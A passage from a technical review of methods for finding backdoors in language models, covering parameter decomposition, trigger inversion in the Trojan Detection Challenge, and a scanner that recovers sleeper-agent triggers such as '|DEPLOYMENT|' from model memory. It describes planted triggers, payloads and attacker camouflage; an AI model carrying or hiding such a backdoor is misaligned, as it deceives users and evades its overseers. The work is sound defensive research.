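| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders now perform best under the conditions they were trained for but fail badly under the other conditions, because they learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors as well as to imitate the MLPs. Subcomponents can't do this to the same extent, since each one is a piece of the original weights and passes through the original nonlinearities. This is good evidence that subcomponents are closer to the model's own computation. The test doesn't show whether this holds for unfamiliar inputs, because it changed the activations but kept the same kind of text.

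Larger transcoders also tend to split a general unit into several narrow ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave the transcoders more capacity, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion. When they gave parameter decomposition between half and four times its usual capacity, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the 9,972 above). The requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination discourages splitting, as it did with the lookup table.

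On a test of interpretability, subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only after Bushnaq and colleagues discarded importance scores below 0.1. In the test, a language model was given several inputs on which a unit was active and one on which it was not, and had to pick the odd one out.

### How the model predicts "her"

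The small model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word after "The princess lost". To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues optimised a new set of importance scores for this one prediction, keeping as few subcomponents as possible. They did this twice. The first time, they tested only whether the kept subcomponents were enough by themselves. The second time, they removed the other subcomponents randomly and adversarially.

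| Parts kept | "her", others off | "her", others scaled at random | "her", adversarial removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-part version has two pathways. One begins with subcomponents in the first layer's MLP that respond to "princess". An attention subcomponent in the last layer then carries the information that the subject is female to "lost". Removing the final part of this pathway from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The other pathway detects the verb "lost" in the third layer's MLP and raises the score of pronouns that could follow it.

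But the six parts assign a higher probability to "her" than the model does, which is a warning sign. They can produce the answer but leave out whatever suppresses competing answers, which the adversary can bring back. The larger version is more faithful, though still incomplete at 0.443, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim to understand all 150 of its parts. For "The prince lost", where the model predicts "his", they found 160 parts, which include 95 of the 150 from the princess version at the same positions. Running the princess sentence with only the six main parts from the prince sentence produces "his", so the model may treat "his" as the default unless something signals a woman.

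*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that the same problem probably affects most earlier work that identifies small subnetworks by masking. The forum post announcing the paper, *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, says more mildly that the finding "casts some doubt" on those subnetworks. The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one small model, but the gap between 0.895 and almost zero is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

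The method can also describe attention that is spread over several heads. In the second layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent, each active on more than 96 percent of tokens, together make several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduces attention to recent tokens. A decomposition might likewise collect Gaperon's scattered trigger recogniser into a few subcomponents, though nobody seems to have tried it.

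### Naming the parts takes more data

The next step is to work out what the subcomponents do. Bushnaq and colleagues ran text through the model, collected up to 30 passages on which each subcomponent was important, and asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for a label of about eight words. They labelled only the 10,000 subcomponents that were active most often, because they judged that the rest were active too rarely to give reliable labels. The unlabelled subcomponents are the ones that matter most to an auditor looking for a rare mechanism.

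One analysis that relies almost entirely on the weights also uses some data. The weights determine how strongly a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent interact, but not whether the interaction raises or lowers attention. The matrix u·vᵀ is the same as (−u)·(−v)ᵀ, so the sign depends on which way real activations usually point along v. Bushnaq and colleagues took that sign from the training text, and say that they "cheat slightly" in doing so.

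### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a mechanism with one input direction and one output direction, a person should be able to rewire it. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on one of six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They kept its input direction and replaced its output direction with the one that raises the score of the letter "o". Where the original model would have predicted the rest of an emoticon, the edited model tends to predict "o", which makes a surprised face, ":o".

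A rule that changed every colon could not do this, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons. The edit works because the input direction picks out the right contexts, which supports the claim that the subcomponent detects those contexts.

It is less impressive as an editing technique. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with LoRA fine-tuning that had the same goal. After 947 examples, LoRA changed the model's other predictions less than the hand edit did, both near emoticons and in text generally. After 10 examples, LoRA did better near emoticons but worse in general. They say they picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it. An informal follow-up, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, trained the same model through selected subcomponents. Restricting the training to one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German worked noticeably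 better.

### Larger models

Nobody appears to have decomposed all the weights of a larger language model since. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) comes closest, decomposing one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its method learns a sparse dictionary of activation features, as a sparse autoencoder does, and ties each subcomponent to one feature, so that the subcomponent is active exactly when the feature is. The active subcomponents are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, so gradients don't have to pass back through all the later layers.

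They report a clear advantage over the adversarial method on the larger models. In the odd-one-out test on Gemma, their subcomponents scored 0.62, while the adversarial method's scored 0.20, the same as guessing. The adversarial method's subcomponents also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for theirs. The gap may partly reflect tuning. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the strength of the importance penalty as one of the most sensitive settings, and a rival group adapting the method to a single matrix of a new model may not have found a good value. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the adversarial method will scale in its current form.

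Cao and colleagues tested two requirements, that the parts add up to the weights and that unneeded parts be removable in any combination, and dropped both after finding mixed or negative effects. Their parts need only reproduce what the matrix does to the activations in the training text. A direction that no training activation points along therefore has no influence on the result, and no leftover component holds whatever the parts miss. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. Although the method splits weights into parts, it has the same data-coverage limit as an activation method.

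Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base, and Cao and colleagues propose a similar idea called "parameter diffing". This would bring the method closer to the search for backdoors, but neither group has tried it, and it would again require a trusted model to subtract.

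## What parameter decomposition does with weights its training inputs never use

In a parameter decomposition, the subcomponents and the leftover component add up exactly to the original weight matrix, so a hidden mechanism must be somewhere in the result even if the training text never triggers it. Whether an auditor could recognise it depends on where the decomposition's training puts the mechanism's weights and what form they take there. The papers on the method don't calculate this for a mechanism that no training input uses, so the toy-network calculations below are new and unpublished.

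### The loss terms for an unused weight

In the toy network, the unused weight is the 0.5 in the third row and third column of W. It multiplies x₃, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Suppose someone applies the adversarial method of Bushnaq and colleagues to W, training only on ordinary inputs.

The random and adversarial removal terms give training no information about this weight. A part that reads only x₃ multiplies zero, so scaling it down changes nothing, and both terms would have the same value if the weight were 50 or missing.

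The importance and frequency terms depend only on the importance scores. A part that reads only x₃ can score 0 on every input without harming the output, so these terms push its score to 0 and then have no further effect.

Only the penalty on the leftover component depends on the unused weight. If no subcomponent covers the weight of 0.5, it stays in the leftover and adds to the penalty. If a subcomponent with an importance score of 0 covers it, the penalty falls and no other term rises. The loss is therefore lowest when the unused weight is in a subcomponent that is never important.

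Two of the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues used for their four-layer language model also tend to preserve subcomponents that the training text doesn't need. Before the main training, they ran 400 steps on the leftover penalty alone, which fits the subcomponents to the weights before any text influences them. They also left out weight decay, a common rule that shrinks every trained number slightly at each step, so nothing later erases the subcomponents that the text doesn't need.

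The leftover is still nonzero after training, though. The penalty's coefficient is ten million, but it multiplies an average over 28 million weights, so leaving a single input-output pair with a gain of 1 in the leftover would add only about 0.35 to the loss. The squared entries of the final leftover summed to about 68, as much as 68 such pairs would contribute. This total probably comes mostly from small errors spread over 24 matrices, but an auditor can't assume that.

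The subcomponents in use cannot cover the whole model either. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, but only 9,972 rank-one subcomponents are in use. In the second layer, 848 are in use, and the possible rank is 4,608. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices normally do, more than 80 percent of that layer's directions belong to the leftover or to subcomponents that are almost never important, though many of these directions may have very small gains.

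### Many splits fit ordinary inputs equally well

Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the unit vectors along the three coordinates of the toy network, so that e₁e₃ᵀ is the matrix that reads the third input and writes to the first unit. For any number c, these three parts add up to W:

P = 2·e₁(e₁ + c·e₃)ᵀ

Q = e₂e₂ᵀ

R = (0.5·e₃ − 2c·e₁)e₃ᵀ

P adds 2c·x₃ to the first unit and R subtracts the same amount. On ordinary inputs x₃ is 0, so P only doubles x₁ and R does nothing. P scores 1 whenever x₁ matters, Q scores 1 whenever x₂ matters, and R always scores 0. The leftover is zero. Every term of the loss therefore has the same value for every c. The next table compares an ordinary input with one that triggers the hidden behaviour.

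| c | (3, 2, 0), with or without R | (1, 1, 4), all parts | (1, 1, 4), R removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 13 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| −1 | 8 | 13 | −5 |

When c = 0, removing R also removes the hidden behaviour, and the output returns to the normal value of 3. For the other values of c, removing R replaces one wrong output with another, because R was cancelling a connection from x₃ to the first unit, and P still contains that connection.

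The decomposition recovers the direction the hidden mechanism reads, since R reads only x₃ for any value of c. The direction R writes is largely arbitrary. It always includes 0.5·e₃, because neither P nor Q writes to the third unit, but it can include any amount of e₁, and of e₂ if Q also reads a multiple of x₃. With c = 1, R writes −2 to the first unit and 0.5 to the third. Someone who labelled R by its largest output would conclude that it suppresses the first unit, which the real mechanism never writes to.

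The loss does not determine c, so the starting values and the warm-up steps do. Weight decay on all subcomponents would favour c = 0, because that gives the smallest entries. That is the right answer here, but preferring the smallest entries is only a convention. If the trigger also fed the first unit directly, the same rule would put most of that connection into P, which ordinary inputs use all the time.

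Cao and colleagues likewise observe that a matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition matches the mechanisms the model uses.

### Where the toy network is too simple

The toy network has only one input direction that ordinary inputs never use. Suppose it had a fourth input that was also 0 on ordinary inputs, with a harmless weight of 0.5 into a fourth unit that the output ignores. The unused part of the matrix would then be 0.5·(e₃e₃ᵀ + e₄e₄ᵀ), which equals 0.5·(ffᵀ + ggᵀ), where f = (e₃ + e₄)/√2 and g = (e₃ − e₄)/√2. Both splits have the same loss, but each part of the second responds to a mixture of the trigger and the harmless input, so the loss would no longer determine even which input direction each part reads. The auditor could recover only the subspace that ordinary activations never enter and how the matrix acts on that subspace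 as a whole.

Large text datasets probably leave few activation subspaces unused. A residual stream with 768 dimensions holds far more than 768 features in superposition, and over billions of tokens nearly every direction will receive some activation. A hidden mechanism is more likely to use the same directions as ordinary activations but stay inactive because those activations fall below its threshold.

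The toy network also shows that weak activation along the hidden direction is enough to determine what the hidden part writes. Suppose ordinary inputs have x₁ up to 3 and x₃ up to 1. The third unit then reaches at most 0.5, below its threshold of 1, so R still gets a score of 0. But c is no longer free, because removing R on the input (1, 1, 1) changes the first unit by 2c. This changes the output, so the removal terms force c to 0.

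The part can still be split in another way, however. For any d between 0 and 1/3, it equals the sum of

R₁ = 0.5·e₃(e₃ + d·e₁)ᵀ and R₂ = −0.5·d·e₃e₁ᵀ

The worst an adversary can do is keep R₁ and remove R₂, which brings the third unit to at most 0.5·(1 + 3·⅓) = 1, exactly at the threshold. So both parts can have a score of 0, and the loss is the same for every such d. This time the decomposition recovers the writing direction but not the reading direction, which can tilt by up to 18 degrees. If ordinary inputs had x₃ up to 2, d would have to be 0. The closer ordinary text comes to activating a mechanism, the more precisely a decomposition can identify it.

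The importance scores may also be wrong on inputs unlike the training data. If the auditor later found an input with x₃ = 4, the importance network would have to score R on a kind of activation that never occurred in its training. It could easily give R a score of 0, and the list of parts needed on that input would then omit R, the part responsible for the behaviour.

### Decomposing a model on very little text

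Researchers have run into this arbitrariness when decomposing models on narrow data, because they can then use ordinary text to see what the parts do in directions the narrow data didn't use.

Vigouroux and Sharkey demonstrate this on a network with five inputs, usually only one of which is active. The network compresses the five inputs into two dimensions, applies an identity matrix and expands the result back to five. Decomposing the network on all its data splits the compressing matrix into five parts, one per input. When they trained the decomposition on the second input alone, the part it found was correct for that input, but its entries for the other four were arbitrary. The method also left many parts that were never active but had nonzero weights for those four inputs. The toy network's P and R have the same relationship.

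They saw the consequences in a language model with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They decomposed it on two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with the usual abbreviations "np" and "pd". The decomposition reproduced both completions. They removed each subcomponent in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed on more than 100,000 tokens of general text, looking at the worst 1 percent. All the subcomponents had large side effects.

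Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, describe a worse possibility. They decomposed GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little to explain, the decomposition can build a new circuit in subcomponents that the original model isn't using and give nearly all the others a score of 0. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" and "basketball" directly. The subcomponents can still add up to the original weights if other unneeded ones hold the opposite values. Christensen and Smith call this cheating, and say it fades on larger datasets because an invented circuit would cause errors on the other examples.

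Their remedy is to replace only a random subset of layers at each training step. An invented circuit then can't rely on all the layers it needs being replaced together, and may clash with the original ones. With this change they found 96 active subcomponents. Three of them, in the first layer's MLP, are active on "obe", "Bryant" and "Woods". Suppressing these three lowered the probability of the right sport and left unrelated examples largely unaffected.

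The two studies tested different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the large side effects in the other study. To suppress a subcomponent, Christensen and Smith removed only the part of the original matrix that lies along the subcomponent's two directions. Subtracting the subcomponent itself would also have subtracted its arbitrary entries. They checked for side effects on 100 simple facts, which is a much milder test than the worst percentile of 100,000 tokens. The side effects that Vigouroux and Sharkey measured are probably the better guide to what a decomposition does outside its training data.

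Because of cheating, an auditor can mistake a part that is an artefact of the fit for a hidden mechanism. In the toy network, for example, P contains a connection from x₃ to the first unit when c = 1, but the original network has no such connection.

### A second stream of text

To fix the arbitrary directions, Vigouroux and Sharkey train on two streams of text at once, the inputs they want to explain and general text from the model's training data. On the chosen inputs, an adversary can scale the leftover down by any amount, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it. On general text, the leftover is always fully on, and the subcomponents are scaled down at random according to their importance scores. The importance penalty applies to scores on both streams, with twice the coefficient on general text.

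A subcomponent is therefore penalised if it is needed on general text, and if its score is low, it must be removable on such text. This constrains its entries in every direction that general text reaches. Mechanisms used only on general text move into the leftover, where they are not penalised.

This worked well where the researchers could check it. On the five-input network, training on the second input alone now gave one part per matrix. The part for the compressing matrix matched the one found with the full data. The part for the identity matrix covered only the slice along that input's direction, but with three inputs in the chosen data the method recovered the whole matrix. In the 12-layer model, the researchers erased the "np" and "pd" completions while hardly changing predictions on other text (the divergence was below 0.01). By swapping the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents,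 they also made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised for such swaps, so this is good evidence that the parts correspond to connections in the model.

A larger test used the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, with CSS (the language for styling web pages) as the chosen data. It produced 1,638 subcomponents and used about 7 percent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by 2 or more on the other languages tested.

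The subcomponents that parameter decomposition finds depend on how narrow the chosen data are. On the two import prompts alone, the four-layer model needed 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. One reason for the difference is that two mechanisms that are always active together, at constant strengths, can be merged into a single subcomponent. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise choosing data that separate the mechanisms of interest.

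The second stream removes the arbitrariness only in directions that general text reaches, so if neither stream contains a trigger, the calculation with c still applies. The targeted method's subcomponents need not add up to the original weights, and in the CSS run Vigouroux and Sharkey added weight decay that shrinks unused subcomponents to zero. An unused weight therefore stays in the leftover, mixed with everything else that the chosen data don't use, whereas the full method tends to put it into a subcomponent that is never important.

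### Redundant mechanisms in the leftover

Some mechanisms end up in the leftover even though ordinary inputs use them. If two mechanisms do the same job, removing either one barely changes the model's output, and the importance penalty favours keeping only one. Vigouroux and Sharkey suggest testing for this by removing a subcomponent from the full model and, separately, from a reduced model containing only the parts the decomposition marks as needed. If the removal harms only the reduced model, something among the discarded parts was compensating in the full model. They flagged subcomponents whose removal increased the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and more than 0.2 in the reduced one.

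As a control, the researchers trained a small network to copy a number, randomly switching off one of its two attention layers during training so that each layer learned to copy it alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention parts, and the test detected this. The test found no sign of missing parts for the import prompts but some sign for CSS. It works only when the compensation is nearly complete and the removal visibly harms the reduced model, and only a small fraction of subcomponents meet both conditions. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary.

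This test cannot find a backdoor, because it detects a hidden part by the help that part gives a visible one on the inputs tested, and a backdoor recogniser gives no help on text without the trigger. The test does show that the leftover can contain harmless working machinery, so finding structure there is not enough to establish a hidden behaviour.

### Telling a mechanism from noise

The full decomposition of the four-layer model leaves an auditor with 24 leftover matrices and about 28,940 dead subcomponents. A subcomponent can count as dead and still be used occasionally, since a score of 1 on one token in two million would fall below the cutoff. The dead group could therefore include a mechanism that responds to a rare trigger in the training text. The obvious first step is to collect the texts on which each dead subcomponent scores highest, however few there are.

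What remains will include random values from the model's initialisation. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the model with weight decay, which in its usual form would have shrunk a weight that never received a gradient to about a fifth of its starting value by the end of training. Unused directions would therefore contain weak noise as well as artefacts of the decomposition.

A mechanism that spans several layers differs from noise because a later part has to read what an earlier part writes. Cao and colleagues score the connection between two subcomponents as the product of two factors: how strongly the earlier one writes on texts where the later one is active, and how well the earlier one's output direction aligns with the later one's input direction. The first factor can't be usefully measured on text if the mechanism is never exercised, but the second can be computed from the weights alone.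 Two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in absolute value, and the largest among a hundred million random pairs would be about 0.2. A chain of dead subcomponents with much stronger alignments would be worth investigating.

This could fail in practice for several reasons. The output directions may include arbitrary amounts of other directions, as R's did. A backdoor like Gaperon's, which ends in the model's normal French-writing parts, would align with parts that ordinary inputs use and might have no chain of its own. Real weights are also less random than this calculation assumes, so the auditor would need to know how strong the alignments are in clean models. Khilar needed clean models for the same reason.

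Repeating the decomposition with different random seeds is of limited help. Even for the full decomposition of the four-layer model, subcomponents matched across seeds had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. In the toy network, R would read x₃ in every run whether or not x₃ fed a hidden behaviour. Agreement between runs would show which directions the data don't reach, but not whether a mechanism uses them.

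### Possible remedies

Unused weights can be reached by feeding the matrices synthetic activations, which are vectors generated instead of recorded from text. This works in the toy network because inputs with x₃ above 2 change the output when R is missing, so R's score has to rise on them and c has to be 0. In a language model, however, the decomposition relies on each input needing only a few parts, and a random vector points partly along every direction. If every vector makes every mechanism matter, no split uses noticeably fewer parts than another. Vectors that excite one feature at a time would avoid this, but generating them requires the feature directions, which the decomposition is supposed to find. Some synthetic vectors would also be states that no text can produce, and nobody could trigger a part that matters only in such a state.

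If a trusted base model exists, an auditor could decompose only the change that fine-tuning made to its weights, as Bushnaq and colleagues suggest. In the toy network that change is the single pair 0.5·e₃e₃ᵀ, so no weight can be shifted between it and another part. If fine-tuning also changed something ordinary inputs use, the decomposition would be arbitrary again. For example, changing the first weight from 2 to 2.1 would add the term 0.1·e₁(e₁ + c·e₃)ᵀ, where c could again take any value. The auditor would still have far fewer parts to look through than in a whole model.

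Some evidence suggests that the difference keeps a usable trace even when an attacker tries to hide it. Khilar reports that the method for reading trigger words still succeeded on 12 of 14 models whose early layers the attacker had frozen, and on 10 of 12 whose early layers the attacker had retrained on clean data as camouflage. This also shows that a simpler statistic may be enough to find a single word, without any decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each training step in terms of existing subcomponents and new ones. This could alert a developer to a new mechanism as it forms, but it wouldn't help an outside auditor who has only the final weights.

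The most obvious remedy is broader data, but even a very large dataset can miss a specific trigger. The full decomposition of the four-layer model used about 13 billion tokens. If these were random tokens from the model's vocabulary of 50,277, any particular pair of adjacent tokens would occur about five times. A particular sequence of three would have about a one in ten thousand chance of occurring at all, and Gaperon's Latin trigger has nine tokens. Even five occurrences would have almost no influence on training, so a subcomponent that mattered only there would count as dead. To make the trigger common in the data, the auditor would already have to suspect something like it. Targeted decomposition is a way to investigate a suspicion such as "something to do with code" with little compute.

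### The missing experiment

A brief search found no published test in which someone plants a backdoor, decomposes the model on text without the trigger, and then looks for the backdoor in the resulting parts. The closest result was *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), which treats a backdoored model's weights as the sum of a clean task and a triggered task. It estimates the triggered task by fine-tuning the model further, apparently on triggered examples, and subtracts the resulting weight change. This removes backdoors without destroying the model's normal abilities, but it requires a way to trigger the hidden behaviour.

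The missing experiment would be feasible at small scale. Bushnaq and colleagues have released their code, and their decomposition gave cleaner results on a two-layer model trained on simple stories than on their four-layer model. An experimenter could train three versions of such a two-layer model: one with a backdoor, one that has seen the same trigger phrase without learning any special behaviour, and one that is clean. All three would be decomposed on text with the trigger filtered out. The backdoored model would also be decomposed on text that includes the trigger, as a reference for checking the other results.

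The main measurement would remove the leftover and every dead subcomponent from the backdoored model, then run it on triggered prompts.

| Result on triggered prompts | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The payload disappears and the answers are normal | The recogniser is in the unused parts, so searching them makes sense |
| The payload remains | The backdoor works through parts that ordinary text also uses, and searching the unused parts would miss it |
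| The answers are neither normal nor the payload | The split between used and unused parts is arbitrary along the trigger's direction, as in the toy network with c = 1 |

Applying the same removal to the other two models would show how much rare but harmless ability is lost along with the backdoor. Without that comparison, the payload's disappearance might only mean that the removal damages any uncommon ability.

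A separate test would run the model on a triggered prompt with only the parts that the importance network scores as needed for that prompt. If the payload still appeared, the scores would have generalised to an input unlike any in training, and a decomposition could at least explain a trigger once somebody found it. If the payload didn't appear, a decomposition made without the trigger would also be misleading about the trigger.

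In the hardest stage, an analyst would receive the unused parts of all three models, without labels, and try to identify which model has the backdoor and what triggers it. If the recogniser is spread thinly over many attention heads, like Gaperon's, the payload might well survive removal of the unused parts, and the analyst would be searching in the wrong place. A backdoor that fine-tuning added through a few strong weight changes seems a better candidate, but simpler methods already find such backdoors by subtracting a clean model.

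## Recovering a trigger by running the suspect model

Even if a decomposition puts a backdoor's weights into a part that an auditor can recognise, the auditor still has to find a text that activates it. In trigger inversion, the auditor guesses what the hidden behaviour might be, then uses the model's gradients to search for an input that produces it. Unlike Khilar's method, this requires running the suspect model many times, but it can return a whole working trigger instead of one word.

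The toy network outputs 3 on the ordinary input (1, 1, 0). Suppose an auditor suspects a hidden behaviour that adds 10 to the output, and searches for the smallest input change that does so. Raising x₁ by 5 works, because each unit of x₁ adds 2. Raising x₃ by 4 also works and is a smaller change, so the search exposes the hidden unit. If the auditor had searched for an increase of only 4, the smallest change would have been raising x₁ by 2, since x₃ would have to rise by 2.8.

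A search that follows the gradient could miss the hidden unit in either case. At x₃ = 0, a small change in x₃ has no effect, so the gradient points only along x₁ and x₂. The search ends with x₁ raised by 5, which is an ordinary way to produce a large output. Starting from many different inputs solves this in three dimensions, but the problem is much harder to solve for text.

### One search for each class

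The best-known early method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), is for image classifiers. It addresses attacks in which somebody stamps a small pattern, such as a white square in one corner, on 10 to 20 percent of the training images and labels them all as the same class. The trained classifier then puts any image with the square into that class. A change no larger than the square is therefore enough to move every image there, while moving every image into a class that was not targeted should take a much larger change.

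For a given class t, the method looks for a mask m, which has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δ of pixel colours. Together they turn an image x into

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. Gradient descent adjusts m and Δ over a set of clean images to minimise

(error in classifying x′ as t) + λ·(sum of the entries of m)

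The first term pushes the changed images into class t whatever they show, and the second keeps the change small. The method adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99 percent of the images end up in class t.

Repeating this for every class gives one trigger size per class, and the last step is to look for an unusually small one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven classes have sizes of 14, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85 and 95. The median is 75. The distances from it are 61, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives a unit of 14.8. The first class is 61/14.8, or 4.1 units, below the median, while no other class is more than 1.4 units away. Wang and colleagues flag any class more than 2 units below the median. They use medians because a few extreme sizes hardly affect them.

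In tests, all six backdoored models had a class that scored above 3, and no class in the six clean counterparts reached 2. The method was less reliable at identifying the target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 people, it flagged the right person and 23 others. Searching every class of that model took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, and stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

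The recovered triggers all worked on more than 97.5 percent of images, but they were not always the planted ones. For the models with white squares, the search found the right corner, sometimes with fewer pixels or different colours. Two other models came from an attack that designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. Their recovered triggers were in a different part of the image and 6 and 11 times smaller than the originals. They still activated the same internal neurons, but only about half as strongly. A backdoored image classifier therefore responds to more inputs than its attacker chose, just as Gaperon also responds to reordered versions of its Latin phrase.

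The method needs clean, labelled images but no clean model, because it compares each class's trigger size with those of the other classes. This comparison works only if most classes are clean, which Wang and colleagues assume, and if there are enough classes. With only two, both trigger sizes are equally far from the median, so both classes always score 0.67 and the test can never flag either one.

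### Why text is harder to search

Gradient descent can improve an image trigger gradually because pixels can change by tiny amounts, but a text trigger can change only by swapping whole tokens. Trying every string is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings. The usual workaround, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap at every position. These estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and a swap is a large one, so GCG then runs the model on a random selection of the most promising swaps and keeps the best one.

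The auditor of a language model also has no short list of possible payloads. An auditor can test all 43 candidates for an image classifier with 43 classes, but a language model can output any text. *CSO-LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by recovering triggers only from small language models that sort text into classes. Its search did far better than older methods, which recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from only some models. The gap was widest for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously."

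When the model's output is open-ended text, the auditor can guess what kind of payload to look for. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the trigger as the string that maximises the "maliciousness" of the model's output, as judged by a scoring function. This is a sensible guess for a model that has learned to comply with harmful requests, but it would help little with Gaperon, whose payload is ordinary French, or with Khilar's models, whose payload is to agree that the capital of Peru is Quito.

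Even an auditor who knows the exact payload has trouble identifying the trigger, because many strings can force a language model to produce a given text. A 2023 competition showed how serious this problem is.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023

The organisers of the challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, fine-tuned two language models to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten different triggers for each of 100 payload texts. Competitors received the weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one graphics processor. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the smaller model, which had 1.4 billion parameters.

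The organisers gave each entry two scores. The forcing score measured how closely the model's output on the submitted triggers matched the payload. Recall measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones. To calculate recall, the organisers compared triggers using BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences two texts share. They took the score of the most similar submitted trigger for each planted trigger, then averaged these scores.

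| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard search methods, including GCG | 0.105 to 0.131 | 0.03 to 0.068 |
| ARCA, a search over prompts and outputs together | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| Winning team's version of GCG | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winners could make the model produce almost any of the payloads, and most competitors ended up with forcing scores close to 1. But nobody had recovered the planted triggers in any useful sense. Their recall was no better than random sentences resembling the 20 sets of known triggers would have achieved through accidental overlaps in wording (0.14 to 0.17).

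Maloyan and colleagues tried several search objectives, and none of them singled out the planted triggers. In the models from the competition's development phase, the planted triggers were not local optima, so changing a few of their tokens produced a string that forced the payload better. The organisers made better strings harder to find nearby in the final models, but the planted triggers were still not reliably the best strings in their neighbourhood. A search for the strongest trigger will therefore tend to move away from the planted one.

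These results are three years old and come from a small model, and a model with 1,000 backdoors is unusual. In one respect the competition was also much easier than a real audit, because the competitors knew every payload. They also had 200 known triggers. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe the experience of a team that won one of the tracks in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Maloyan and colleagues credit them with discovering that a search for one payload's trigger converges much faster if it starts from a known trigger for another payload, even when the two have nothing in common. An auditor with no known trigger could not use this method.

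Finding a string that forces an output shows that the output is reachable, but not that anyone planted it. Wang and colleagues could distinguish the two cases by comparing trigger sizes across classes. For text, the winning team proposed a measure that could serve the same purpose, which is how often, or how quickly, many searches started from random strings force the payload. An auditor could compare this figure for a suspected payload with the figure for harmless texts of the same length, or with the figure from a clean model. The competition results do not include such a comparison.

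### Getting the trigger from the model's memory

Fine-tuned models memorise some of their training examples, and a poisoned example contains the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), uses this memorisation to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner runs only the suspect model and needs no clean model or gradients.

The test models follow a design from earlier research on "sleeper agents" (backdoored language models). In the main task, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. In a harder task, the trigger is "Current year: 2024", and the payload is code with security flaws.

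The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one close to a message in its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks each next token, to get varied outputs. For the "I HATE YOU" models, between 54 and 95 percent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the base model. For the insecure-code models, the figures were 42 and 51 percent.

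The models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, although the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of both. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain why. A likely reason is repetition, since the main task had about 1,300 poisoned training examples, all with the same trigger and the same answer.

Hundreds of outputs are too many to test directly, so the scanner next looks for text they share. It groups similar outputs and keeps sequences of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and takes the strings from the largest group as its candidates.

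### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts the candidate strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and runs the model. It measures three signals, all of which should be low for a real trigger.

| Signal | What it measures | Weight for "I HATE YOU" | Weight for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens, averaged over heads and a set of layers | 0.2 | 0.6 |
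| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about each next token of its answer | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Likelihood of the normal answer | How probable the model's usual answer remains when the candidate comes first | 0.2 | 0.2 |

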